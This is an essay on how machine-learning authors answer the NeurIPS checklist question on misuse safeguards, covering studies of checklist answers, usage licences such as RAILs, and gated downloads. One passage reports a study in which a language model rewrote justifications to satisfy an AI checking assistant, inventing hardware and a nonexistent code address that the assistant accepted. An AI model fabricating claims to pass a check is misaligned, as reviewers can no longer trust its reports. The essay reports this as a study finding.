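The source of the training data matters for some other harms. For example, a model can't leak private hospital records it was never trained on. But the source has almost no effect on what people can make a generator do. The obvious way to misuse a sign-language generator is to make a real deaf person appear to sign something they never signed, and this works equally well whether the training videos were public or secret. Public data can even make misuse easier, because other people can use the same data to rebuild the model.

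Liu and Gan had better reasons available. They state under another checklist item that they release no new datasets, models or code, which is enough to justify N/A. However, they also promise code in their answer on reproducibility, so they would need to reconcile the two answers. They could also have mentioned the model's limits. One of their two datasets seems to consist largely of German weather forecasts; an example they show describes sunshine, and rain between the Lower Rhine and East Frisia. A generator trained only on such sentences would be poorly suited to faking a confession. The other dataset is broader, so to make this argument they would have had to test how well the model handles sentences unlike its training data.

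An author might also argue that the model is too weak to misuse, which can be a good reason. A generator that makes pictures of frogs and lorries 32 pixels wide is no use for deepfakes, and many papers on the theory of image generation train models that produce images of about that size. The authors only have to state the size and subjects of the images.

Arguing that a model is too weak to misuse is riskier for larger models, because the model has to be too weak for even the least demanding misuse. A fake video can humiliate somebody in a group chat without being good enough to convince a bank. Authors also rarely want to make this argument, since it is awkward to make alongside a claim of state-of-the-art results. The FaithfulFaces team could hardly have made it while reporting that its model beats a leading commercial tool.

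### Good purposes and bare assertions

*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent the kind of misuse that portrait animators make possible. The method changes each colour value in a photograph by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. If somebody then feeds the photograph to a video generator, the video no longer preserves the person's appearance faithfully.

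The method interferes with how the generator uses the photograph. While making the video, the generator repeatedly compares each part of the video with the photograph and copies details from it. The researchers search for a pattern of changes that weakens this connection and strengthens the connections between parts of the video, so that the video drifts away from the original. They tested the method on three generators with different designs.

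The paper justifies N/A by saying that the work "focuses on preventing the misuse of Image-to-Video models" and that it releases no "high-risk artifacts". The first reason describes the work's purpose, which doesn't determine what others can do with a release. For example, researchers who build deepfake detectors need deepfakes to train them on. If they publish the generator they used, it is as useful to a harasser as any other generator, even though their purpose is defensive.

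N/A is still the right answer for I2V-DETACH because the team provides code that adds faint noise to photographs. Someone could misuse it by studying how to remove the protection, or by spoiling pictures that somebody else wants to animate. Both would do far less harm than a new video generator could. The justification would have been better if it had described the code and left out its purpose.

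The phrase "high-risk artifacts" is also ambiguous. A team that releases no high-risk models may have released no models, or only ones it considers low-risk. Liu and Gan write that they release no models "that pose a high risk for misuse", and their other answers show that they release no models at all. Lee and colleagues use a similar phrase but do provide code. Readers have to compare several checklist items to find out which case applies.

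Without further explanation, "N/A, because our model is not high-risk" only repeats the answer and gives readers no way to check it. The authors may well have had a good reason, which they could usually give in a few more words, such as "we release a classifier with ten output labels" or "we release code but no weights".

### When No is the better answer

An author who answers N/A claims that the release doesn't have a high risk of misuse, while one who answers No acknowledges only that the paper describes no safeguards. If a release has no safeguards and its authors can't decide whether the risk is high, No is the safer choice because it is accurate either way.

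"No" is clearly the right answer if a team releases a face-swapping model with no filter, no terms and no control over downloads. "Yes" would be false because there are no safeguards, and so would "N/A" because the risk is high. The team may still have reasons for omitting safeguards. For example, users could delete any filter from the code in a minute, or other researchers may need unrestricted weights to build detectors. Those reasons belong in the justification for a "No", but they don't show that the risk is low.

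The NeurIPS instructions call a No "perfectly acceptable" if the authors justify it properly, for example when they leave out error bars because these would take too much computing. Authors still seem to worry that a No will count against them. But four of the six teams answered No at least once on other questions. Navard and Lim explained that repeated training runs on eight expensive processors were impractical, and Lee and colleagues stated that they don't report ethics-board approval for their survey of viewers. None of the six answered No on safeguards, though N/A was correct for the teams that released nothing.

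It is reasonable to limit the use of No, because if researchers gave that answer for every galaxy classifier and tumour model without safeguards, it would no longer help reviewers find the releases that need attention. Authors who have a specific reason to think the risk is low should therefore answer N/A and give the reason. No is for releases with a serious risk and no safeguards, and for cases where authors looked at the risk and remained unsure.

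### A procedure for choosing an answer

Authors can work through the question in five steps:

1. List everything people will be able to download or use once the paper is out, including weights, adapters, data and online demos. If there are no models or data on the list, answer N/A and say so. Check this again before submitting the final version.
2. For each item, write down the most harmful thing somebody could do with it without much extra work. Include simple modifications and combinations with common tools.
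3. Compare this with what the same person can already do using the best free alternative. Consider cost, skill, speed and quality.
4. If the item can't do serious harm, or clearly adds very little to what people can already do, answer N/A and give that reason.
5. Otherwise, including if you are unsure, look for safeguards that apply to the copy people will download. If there are some, describe them in the paper and answer Yes. If there are none, either add one or answer No and explain why.

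A release with several items needs a Yes or a No if any one of them reaches step 5, so "not applicable" is the wrong answer when a harmless model is released with a risky dataset.

The following three releases are invented, as are all their numbers.

A group trains an image encoder, a network that turns any photograph into a list of 768 numbers, which other researchers can use to sort images or find similar ones. The group releases the weights but not the training photographs. The most harmful easy use is probably identifying strangers from photographs of their faces. Nobody designed the encoder for this, but it may have learned to do it if the training photographs included many faces.

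The group can find out in an afternoon. It shows the encoder pairs of face photographs and measures how often it can tell whether they show the same person. The encoder is right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for a popular public encoder and 99% for a free face-recognition model. Somebody who wanted to identify strangers would obviously use the face-recognition model, so the group can stop at step 4:

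> N/A. We release only the weights of a general-purpose image encoder, which outputs feature vectors and cannot generate images or text. Without further training, it matches faces about as well as an existing public encoder and much worse than free face-recognition models (Appendix C).

If the result had been 98%, the output would still be a list of numbers, but the group would in effect be releasing a face-recognition model. The group would need to compare the encoder carefully with the free alternatives, especially on blurred or partly covered faces, before answering N/A.

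**A vision-language model for charts.** A second group takes a public vision-language model and trains an adapter that helps it read values from charts. NeurIPS gives pre-trained language models as an example of high risk, and the base model includes one. But the group is responsible for what the adapter adds. Users have to get the base model from its developer, and they can misuse it with or without the adapter.

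Reading charts more accurately is of little use to a misuser. The remaining worry is that the training may have weakened the model's refusals. The group sends the same 200 harmful requests to the model with and without the adapter. The base model refuses 180 and the adapted model refuses 178, a difference small enough to be chance:

> N/A. We release an adapter that improves how a public vision-language model reads charts. Users must get the base model from its developer under its terms. In our tests, the adapted model refused harmful requests about as often as the base model (Appendix D).

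If the adapted model had refused only 90 requests, the adapter would also have been a tool for removing refusals, and N/A would have been the wrong answer even though the group only wanted to read charts. The group's best response would have been to add examples of refusals to the training data, retrain and repeat the test.

For convenience, the group might instead merge the adapter into the base model and publish the complete weights. People could then get the whole model from the group without seeing the original developer's terms. The group should pass those terms on, and it could reasonably answer Yes and describe them.

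A third group releases the weights of a portrait animator much like Loki. Anyone with a photograph of a colleague could film themselves talking and get a video of the colleague making the same movements. This would take no further training and hardly any skill, and the videos could be used for fraud and harassment.

The existence of similar tools may not be enough for the group to stop at step 4. Under broader impacts, Navard and Lim argue that their approach doesn't fundamentally change the risk compared with existing animators. All five systems they compare Loki with have released weights, which supports their argument. But they also report that Loki follows the movements in the source video as well as or better than the others, and that it needs about 43% fewer parameters than one of the leading systems, which makes it easier to run. An animator that is more faithful and easier to run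 could well be more useful to a misuser. If the invented model has similar advantages, the group can't say that it clearly adds very little, and has to go on to step 5.

It decides to control downloads and to label the videos:

> Yes. People could use our weights to make deceptive videos of real people, so we give them only to researchers who identify themselves and accept terms that forbid depicting anyone without consent. Our code also adds a visible label to every video (Section 6).

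A group that wanted to release the same weights to everyone, with no terms or label, could still give an accurate answer:

> No. People could use our weights to make deceptive videos of real people. We release the weights without safeguards because users could easily remove a label and several free animators already exist. We compare our model with these animators and discuss the added risk in Section 6.

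Reviewers who find this release unwise can flag it for ethics review. They can also check the comparison in Section 6 and dispute it if the new model is much better than the free ones. Both would be harder if the group had instead written that its model was not high-risk.

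## What is known about how carefully authors answer

Six papers are too few to show how authors usually answer the safeguards question. NeurIPS has printed the completed checklists with accepted papers since 2024, so anyone could count the answers, but nobody seems to have published a count. The closest evidence is in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, where Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) report that "a significant portion" of authors chose N/A on safeguards in 234 checklists from that year's submissions. They don't give a percentage. Everyone in the study had volunteered for help with their checklist, so they were probably more careful than most authors.

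There is better evidence about a related question, which is whether authors discuss the risks of their work at all.

### The risk question at a language conference

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published checklists from EMNLP 2025, one of ACL's main conferences. They collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, with 23 questions per paper. (They give the number of papers as 3,124 in one place, but probably swapped two digits, since only 3,214 fits the number of answers.) Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 were in Findings, which takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation.

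The counts of checklist answers are probably reliable, although software had to extract the answers from PDFs. An early version of the software misread tick boxes and lost justifications, and was only about 75% accurate on 30 papers. In the final version, a language model takes the justifications from the extracted text and reads the tick boxes from an image of the page. Jinnath and Zhao compared the final version's output with the original PDFs for 71 papers and found three errors in 2,911 items.

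It is harder to say what the counts mean, partly because the main results are percentages of different things:

| Main-track result | Percentage of what | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1,809 checklists | Did not answer Yes when asked if they discussed risks |
| 17.1% | 223 No answers to the risk question | Left the justification empty |
| 44.9% | 2,074 No answers that needed a justification, on all questions | Wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing |
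| 15.5% | 1,809 checklists | Contradicted themselves at least once |

Jinnath and Zhao describe the 53% as authors who dismiss the potential risks of their work. They don't say how many answered No and how many N/A, but the 223 No answers are only about 12% of the main-track checklists. The remaining 41% or so, roughly 740 papers, must be mostly N/A. ACL doesn't require a justification for N/A, so most of the 53% didn't have to give a reason. NeurIPS asks for one, so its N/A answers may be more informative.

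The 17.1% is also only about 38 papers. Their authors answered No to "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", so they admitted only to not discussing risks. Jinnath and Zhao go further and describe them as claiming, without explanation, that their work carries no risks.

Some of the dismissals may be correct. A paper that fixes labelling errors in a grammar dataset, for example, may have no risks worth discussing. Jinnath and Zhao think no author should dismiss the question, but they did not read the papers to check which ones had risks to discuss. Their results also don't show how many models had safeguards, because the question is only about whether risks were discussed.

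Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors answered Yes on risks but pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings. They have not yet checked systematically how often this happens, so the roughly 47% who answered Yes is best treated as an upper limit on the share of papers that discuss risks.

### Short answers and contradictions

Jinnath and Zhao judged justifications by length, counting those over ten words as adequate and shorter ones as failures. "We release code but no weights" fails, although it is enough to justify an N/A on safeguards. One of their own examples of how to explain a No, an eight-word statement that the authors used the artifacts under their original licence, would also fail. A long justification can also lack content. The 213 justifications with no text are better evidence of carelessness than the 721 short ones.

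Authors left out the justification more often on the question about risks than on any other question. Among those who answered No, 17.1% left it empty on risks, compared with 3.1% on whether they had included information about their use of AI assistants. The form is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same people answered both questions.

Contradictory answers are probably the clearest sign of haste. The ACL checklist follows general questions with detailed ones, so an author who says they neither used nor created any artifacts (such as code, data or models) should not then say they documented them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 main-track checklists (15.5%, although their abstract says 6%) and in 18.1% of Findings checklists. Most of these slips are harmless, and the conference could prevent them by disabling the detailed questions after a No, as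 the researchers recommend. But they suggest that one author in six or seven did not read through the completed form.

Authors also seem to use No and N/A interchangeably. Among the justifications for No, Jinnath and Zhao found "Not applicable to our work" and a statement that licensing did not apply because the authors neither used nor released any datasets or models. If NeurIPS authors do the same, a count of the safeguards answers would be hard to interpret without the justifications.

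All of this comes from one year of one organisation's conferences, and only from accepted papers. Computer-vision researchers may be more careful or less.

### How much the rules matter

NeurIPS ran something close to a natural experiment when it required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and made it optional in 2021.

Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers from 2020. They read every statement of 60 words or fewer and concluded that in 185 papers, about 10%, the authors had in effect opted out. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers, where NeurIPS had explicitly allowed it, but in only 2% of applications papers. This is some evidence that authors use "not applicable" where it makes sense.

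The other 90% mostly wrote one short paragraph. Statements averaged 169 words across all papers and 166 in computer vision. Those in language papers averaged 223, excluding the 4,337-word statement in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Authors used words like "positive" about 4.6 times per statement and words like "negative" about 3.6 times, though this is a crude way to measure tone. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on the statement.

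In 2021, most authors stopped writing impact statements. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in only 32.9%. Among other rule changes, the conference had begun counting discussions of negative impacts towards the page limit. These changes explain the drop much better than machine-learning research becoming that much safer in a year. An author's silence about risk may therefore reflect the conference's requirements more than the model's risks.

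The 2021 study by Liu and colleagues also comes closest to counting safeguards. In a random sample of 231 statements, they found 26 (11%) in which authors proposed a way to reduce the harm and five (2.2%) in which authors reported having put one into practice. These measures were against any kind of harm, not just misuse, and many of the authors probably released nothing that needed protection. Still, 14% of the statements mentioned malicious users, several times the share that reported putting any measure into practice.

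### What authors change when something checks their answers

If authors answer hastily, a second look should change some answers. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues tested an automated assistant that let authors check their answers before submitting. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, received the paper, the official guidance, and the authors' answer and justification. It then wrote a comment and marked the answer as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results. They uploaded 184 different papers, some more than once, for a total of 234 uploads.

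Authors resubmitted 40 papers for a second check and had changed at least one answer in 22 of them, though one of these changes was just filling in a blank checklist. In most of the other 21, they changed a single answer. Five authors changed their answer from N/A to Yes on whether they had documented their new data, code or models, and three did the same on broader impacts. Authors rewrote at least one justification in 39 of the 40 papers, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length.

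This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some N/A answers are first guesses that authors change when questioned. No comparison group reread their checklists without the assistant, and authors who upload a paper twice are unusually willing to revise.

The assistant did not reliably identify which answers needed revising. Every author received requests for improvement on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half of the authors received them on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of the set-up. In another, it wrongly inferred from the word "interpretability" that the study had human participants. On safeguards, its most common kind of comment was general advice about ethics and privacy, which appeared on 199 of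 the 234 checklists. Many authors who had correctly answered N/A must therefore have received it. Still, about 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant found it useful.

The assistant was also easy to fool. Goldberg and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the justifications to satisfy the assistant, without changing the papers. After three rounds, the average score had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented computer hardware for one paper and a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded in its summary of the experiment that such a tool may be a poor substitute for human review.

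The result also weakens the case for one of Jinnath and Zhao's recommendations, a minimum word count for justifications. A chatbot can now write fifty plausible words in seconds about why an author's model is low-risk. A conference would learn more by asking for a fact that reviewers can check, such as whether the authors release weights.

Human reviewers may not make much use of the answers either. When NeurIPS tried a reproducibility checklist in 2019, only 34% of reviewers said the answers had helped them evaluate the paper, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Questions about consequences are also hard to check. For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (2026), Wielinga had five people fill in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 published papers. On a shared set of papers, they agreed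 less about broader impacts than about whether a paper stated its limitations.

### Is the checklist boilerplate?

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the questions on the NeurIPS checklist rather than to how authors answer them. In *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), he calls the checklist "ridiculous infantilizing boilerplate". He points out that it has grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, and complains that nobody has explained whether its rules on statistics improve the papers. The 2021 programme chairs called the checklist "experimental", and he notes that the experiment has no control group.

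The chairs wanted to guide authors without burdening them much, and Recht's word count is a fair objection about the burden. But most of his post is about error bars. He quotes the safeguards question and dismisses it with "Come on, folks!" without giving an argument. That question and its guidance take up only about 140 words of the template.

Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study of the 2021 impact statements, replied to Recht in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), which also concerns statistics. She too has doubts about the "crazy long" checklist, but thinks critics who offer no other way to hold authors to their claims in effect accept the status quo. The statistician Andrew Gelman took a position between them in a comment on her post, and also published the comment as *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He thinks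 checklists can be useful, but that compulsory ones should meet a higher standard than optional ones and that this one is far too detailed.

Recht is right that the benefits are unproven. None of these studies shows that a checklist made a paper better or a release safer, and the empty justifications and contradictions at EMNLP are what one would expect if many authors regard the form as a chore. But the evidence doesn't support abolishing the safeguards question either, because questions evidently affect what authors write, at least when the conference insists on an answer. Nine in ten authors wrote about impacts when NeurIPS required it, but only a third did once the requirement ended. Some authors who used the assistant also changed an N/A to a Yes.

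Nobody has tested whether the safeguards question affects what authors release. NeurIPS could test this by showing the question to a random half of authors and comparing the licences, filters and access rules on the models each half releases.

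## Usage restrictions: licences, terms and gated downloads

A written rule about use is the easiest safeguard to add to a released model. Authors can choose one in an afternoon without changing how the model works. It can't physically prevent misuse, so its value depends on who reads it, who agrees to it and who could enforce it.

### Four ways to restrict use

The table lists the four common forms, roughly from weakest to strongest.

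| | What users have to do | Who can enforce it | What happens to modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | Nothing | Nobody | People can share them without the statement |
| Licence with forbidden uses | Avoid the listed uses | The releaser, by ending the licence or suing | People who share them usually have to pass on the list |
| Research-only licence | Use the model only for research | The releaser, in the same ways | The limit usually still applies, but users may not hear of it |
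| Gated access | Identify themselves, accept terms or get approval | The releaser, by refusing the download | Anyone who has the files can post a copy without the gate |

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, is an early example of a vision model with a statement of intended use. It scores how well a caption fits a picture, so people can use it to sort pictures into any categories they can put into words. In CLIP's information sheet, *Model Card*, OpenAI names AI researchers as the primary intended users and declares any deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. It says surveillance and face recognition are always out of scope, however well the model performs. OpenAI explains that CLIP's performance varied with the categories people chose, so untested use could do harm.

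These statements aren't binding, because the licence in OpenAI's code repository allows commercial use. In the forum thread *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, someone asks about putting a multilingual version of CLIP into a commercial app. Another user replies that this is fine, since that version has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that permits any use. Qualcomm, a chip maker, offers the model for computers in cars on its *OpenAI-Clip* page and lists the licence as MIT. Neither use breaks a rule, but honest readers can still learn from the card what OpenAI tested and what worried it, which is much of what a statement of intended use should include under the NeurIPS Code.

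A licence that forbids certain uses makes permission to use the model conditional. If somebody breaks the terms, the releaser can withdraw permission or sue. Someone shown in a fake photograph made with the model normally can't enforce the licence, because they are not a party to it. They therefore depend on the research group that released the model to notice the breach and be willing to pay a lawyer.

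Research-only licences forbid use in any product, even a harmless one. The *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, meant for researchers publishing AI papers, come in a research-only version and an open one. The research-only version relaxes some of the use restrictions, on the grounds that research is already a narrow purpose.

Usage restrictions are easily lost when people modify a model. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Central Kurdish speech models built from the weights of F5-TTS, a public text-to-speech model. Those weights are for non-commercial use only. The makers of the Kurdish models don't mention this on the model's page or the dataset's, so a Kurdish developer could break the restriction without knowing it exists.

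Of these restrictions, only gated access can stop people before they have the files. On Hugging Face, releasers can require people to log in and accept terms, then approve requests automatically or one at a time. Automatic approval stops only people who are unwilling to complete those steps, but it records who agreed to the terms. People may still be unable to read what they are agreeing to. In June 2024, a user called Mihaiii pointed out in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that a gated model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, required agreement to guidelines that nobody could open. The maintainers then corrected the link.

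### What a Responsible AI License contains

The best-known licences that forbid certain uses are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. The two essential parts of a RAIL are a list of forbidden uses and a clause that passes the list on to modified versions.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared 77 clauses from seven such licences and sorted them into 22 kinds of forbidden use. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most covered privacy, and only some covered medical or military uses. Two of the 22 matter especially for vision models: changing a real person's appearance or voice without their informed consent, and identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement.

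Most clauses simply forbid a use, so their wording matters. The BigScience OpenRAIL licence, which a research collaboration wrote for its language model BLOOM, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Most people would recognise harassment, but "disparage" also covers a cartoonist mocking a minister.

The clause about modified versions works like "copyleft" in software, where anyone who builds on a program must share the result under the same terms. Suppose the group with the outlining model releases it under a RAIL that forbids unlawful surveillance, and a company trains it further on footage from shops and publishes the result. The company must put the same ban in its own licence, and so must anyone who builds on the company's version. If the company uses the MIT licence instead, it breaks the group's terms, but its customers see only the MIT licence and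 have no reason to suspect a ban. The group has a claim against the company, but it is much less clear whether the group could also act against the customers.

An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that forbids certain uses but adds no other limits, such as "research only". Users may copy, change, share and sell the model as long as they pass on the list of forbidden uses with it.

### How many models have use restrictions

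RAILs spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found them on 1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024, when only the Apache licence was more common. Much of the growth came from image generation. Stable Diffusion was released under a RAIL, and text-to-image models were the most common type of model with one. RAILs ranked only fourth among licences by number of downloads, so many of the most popular models used other licences.

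McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found RAILs on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. They describe RAIL adoption as growing. The number of models with RAILs has risen to about 79,000, but their share has fallen since the earlier study, unless the two studies counted differently.

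*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (RedMonk, 2026) scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that OpenRAIL was the third most common licence family, behind Apache and MIT. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a standard open-source licence. But almost 70% of all models had no licence, so most had no written usage restrictions.

Large developers have also written their own restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the models it covers have custom licences with rules on acceptable use, such as the one for Meta's Llama models. Another 3.4% belong to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate use policy. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), licences with such rules account for a growing share of downloads, mostly taken from licences that allow any use.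 A typical model therefore has no use restrictions, but people who download popular models encounter them fairly often.

### Whether the restrictions survive

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a model's licence terms when software uses the model. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, and analysed the code to check that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They then compared the licences of the remaining software projects, about 136,000 in all, with those of the models.

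Of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, the category that includes RAILs, only 0.4% had such a licence themselves. Across all models, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project violated the model's licence by the researchers' rules. In 85% of these violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one, such as MIT.

The 35.5% violation rate probably overstates how many developers did something wrong. A typical program contains the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the developer may never have shared the weights. Whether the developer must still pass on the use restrictions depends on the wording of each licence. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules for comparing licences. It is 3.2% under the European Commission's rules, which were not written with use restrictions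 in mind.

The low survival rate is harder to dismiss. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) gives a rate ten times higher for machine-learning licences, but still only 4.2%, so people who use the finished software will rarely see the restrictions. This doesn't mean that they do anything the restrictions forbid, since most software has nothing to do with harassment or weapons.

No one seems to have made a comparable count for RAIL models that others retrain and release as new models, which is the more important case for misuse. The indirect evidence is discouraging. RedMonk notes that some models have an Apache label even though their makers trained them using Llama, whose licence doesn't allow this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that only 4.2% came with the full text of their licence. If releasers seldom include even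 the short MIT text, they are probably not careful with a long list of forbidden uses.

A releaser would also have trouble noticing a forbidden use. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking whether users follow a licence's terms are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains a certain model, but not whether someone is using it to harass a colleague. McDuff and colleagues suggest putting hidden marks in a model's output and creating a public place to report violations, but they admit that university groups may struggle to follow what happens to their models.

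Stable Diffusion's licence lists forbidden uses, but people still made the deepfake versions that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Nobody knows how many others the licence deterred.

*Don't Trust the Label* tells rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises those who need compliance to add a contract or gated access.

### Ai2's licences for low, medium and high risk

Ai2 was once unusually explicit about what to ask of users when the risk is low. It wrote three ImpACT licences for its language-model project OLMo, for low-, medium- and high-risk releases. Dumas, Nam and colleagues explain in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project* how Ai2 assigned the levels. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists scored the likelihood and impact of six types of harm, only one of which was malicious use. The group also considered how unique and novel the model or dataset was, which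 is close to assessing marginal risk.

The licences for the two extremes are Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) and Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024).

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Six, including military surveillance and predicting who will commit a crime | The same six |
| Sharing the original | Yes, if the forbidden uses go with it | No |
| Making modified versions | Yes | Yes, for internal use |
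| Sharing modified versions | Yes, if the forbidden uses go with them | No |
| Owner of modified versions | The user | Ai2 and its licensors |
| Report on intended use | Required before releasing a modified version | Not required |
| Forbidden use that the user doesn't remedy within 30 days | Ai2 can end the licence and publicly name the user | The same |

The medium-risk licence falls in between. Users may share modified versions but not the original.

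The risk level therefore determined what people could share, but somebody with a low-risk dataset had to avoid the same uses as somebody with a high-risk model. The low-risk licence required more paperwork, because only people who could share modified versions had to report on them.

The list of forbidden uses would not suit every model. It bans publishing machine-made content without saying so, but it does not specifically ban sexual images of real people, which is the misuse that matters most for a portrait animator. Someone who made such an image and clearly labelled it as fake might not break the rules. Dumas and colleagues say they considered which uses existing law might already cover and which were too vague to enforce, and this may explain the gap.

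Dumas and colleagues expected community norms, rather than lawsuits, to be the main means of enforcement, so Ai2 reserved the right to name violators. Naming could well deter a company or a university laboratory, but an anonymous harasser has no reputation to lose, and Ai2 would first have to identify them.

### Why Ai2 changed course

Ai2 released Dolma, the collection of text it used to train OLMo, under an ImpACT licence in August 2023. Eight months later, Ai2 announced in *Making a switch* (2024) that Dolma would move to ODC-BY, a licence that allows any use as long as people credit the source.

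Ai2 explained that researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting what data closed models might have been trained on, and had asked for more flexibility. In its summary of the ImpACT licences, Ai2 counts a model trained on any part of a dataset as a derivative of it, so anyone who wanted to release a model trained partly on Dolma would have had to send Ai2 a report and impose the list of forbidden uses on their own users. After the change, people could apply the new terms to copies they already had and choose a different licence for anything they had built.

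Ai2's decision about the restrictions on Dolma is good evidence that use restrictions can get in the way of honest researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether they deter anyone else. Ai2 did not say that the restrictions had failed to prevent misuse, or that Dolma had turned out to be less risky. It also kept a safeguard that doesn't depend on users' cooperation, since it had removed personal information and hateful content from the data as far as its tools allowed.

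Ai2 now generally releases models under Apache 2.0. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists this licence for the language model Olmo 3.1, and Voxel51's *allenai/Molmo2-8B* page lists it for Molmo2, which interprets images and video. Ai2's separate *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) rule out harassment, fraud, sexually explicit content and many other uses, but exempt scientific research from the whole list.

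The guidelines are probably weaker than the old licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, because it grants broad rights without conditions and people receive them without having to accept anything. Ai2 can cut off someone who misuses a model hosted on its own servers. But for someone who has downloaded Apache-licensed weights without passing a gate, the guidelines are closer to OpenAI's advice about CLIP.

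### Is a model with forbidden uses open source?

The main principled objection to RAILs comes from the open-source movement. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. OSI's older definition for software explicitly rules out licences that exclude a field of activity. A model whose licence prohibits military surveillance therefore does not meet OSI's definition, even if its weights, code and data are all public. OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* observes that custom licences are increasingly popular and that many conflict with the spirit of open source.

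There are practical reasons for the rule. A developer who combines twenty components under the MIT licence knows what is allowed, but would need a lawyer to work through twenty different lists of forbidden uses. Some licences can't be combined at all. McDuff and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers who build on code under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL.

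Supporters of RAILs largely concede the point about the name. McDuff and colleagues agree that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms, and they want the restrictions to be optional. They and others dispute that models should have to meet a standard written for software. *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a chapter in The Turing Way handbook for researchers, argues that open-source licences do not account for what models can do and so are poorly suited to responsible use.

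An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defends OpenRAILs by comparing them with the GPL, which developers widely respect as an expression of shared values, whatever its exact legal terms. The comparison is only partly convincing, because violations of OpenRAILs can be harder to detect. Someone who breaks the GPL by selling a closed product leaves evidence in the product that other programmers can find, whereas a humiliating picture in a private chat doesn't show which model made it or under what licence.

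Because of OSI's objection, authors who forbid certain uses of their model should describe it as "open-weight" or "available under an OpenRAIL licence", not as open source. Whether the restrictions are worth having is a separate question, and developers seem undecided. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back, while DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence.

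### Two papers that promise only a licence

Two papers from 2026 answer Yes to the NeurIPS question on safeguards, and both rely for that answer on a licence that people can't yet read.

In *RaPD*, Ge, Guan and colleagues (2026) present an image generator that turns a written description into a picture at any resolution. They acknowledge under broader impacts that people could misuse it for disinformation or non-consensual imagery. As a safeguard, they plan to release the weights with "a usage license that prohibits malicious uses". They don't name the licence or define "malicious".

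In *FA-LAM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) turn a single portrait photograph into a three-dimensional head that users can animate and view from any side. In the checklist answer on safeguards, they write that they will "properly give access to users with license only", which could mean that they will check each applicant or just that a licence file will accompany the download. In an appendix, they name deepfakes as a risk and say they release the code and models under a non-commercial academic licence that forbids deceptive uses and violations of privacy. Elsewhere in the checklist, they say that the code and data still await approval because of a commercial collaboration.

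A licence can justify answering Yes, but neither team had one in place when it filled in the checklist. Yes was therefore premature, as it would have been for Loki. "No, but we plan to release the weights under the following licence" would have been more accurate.

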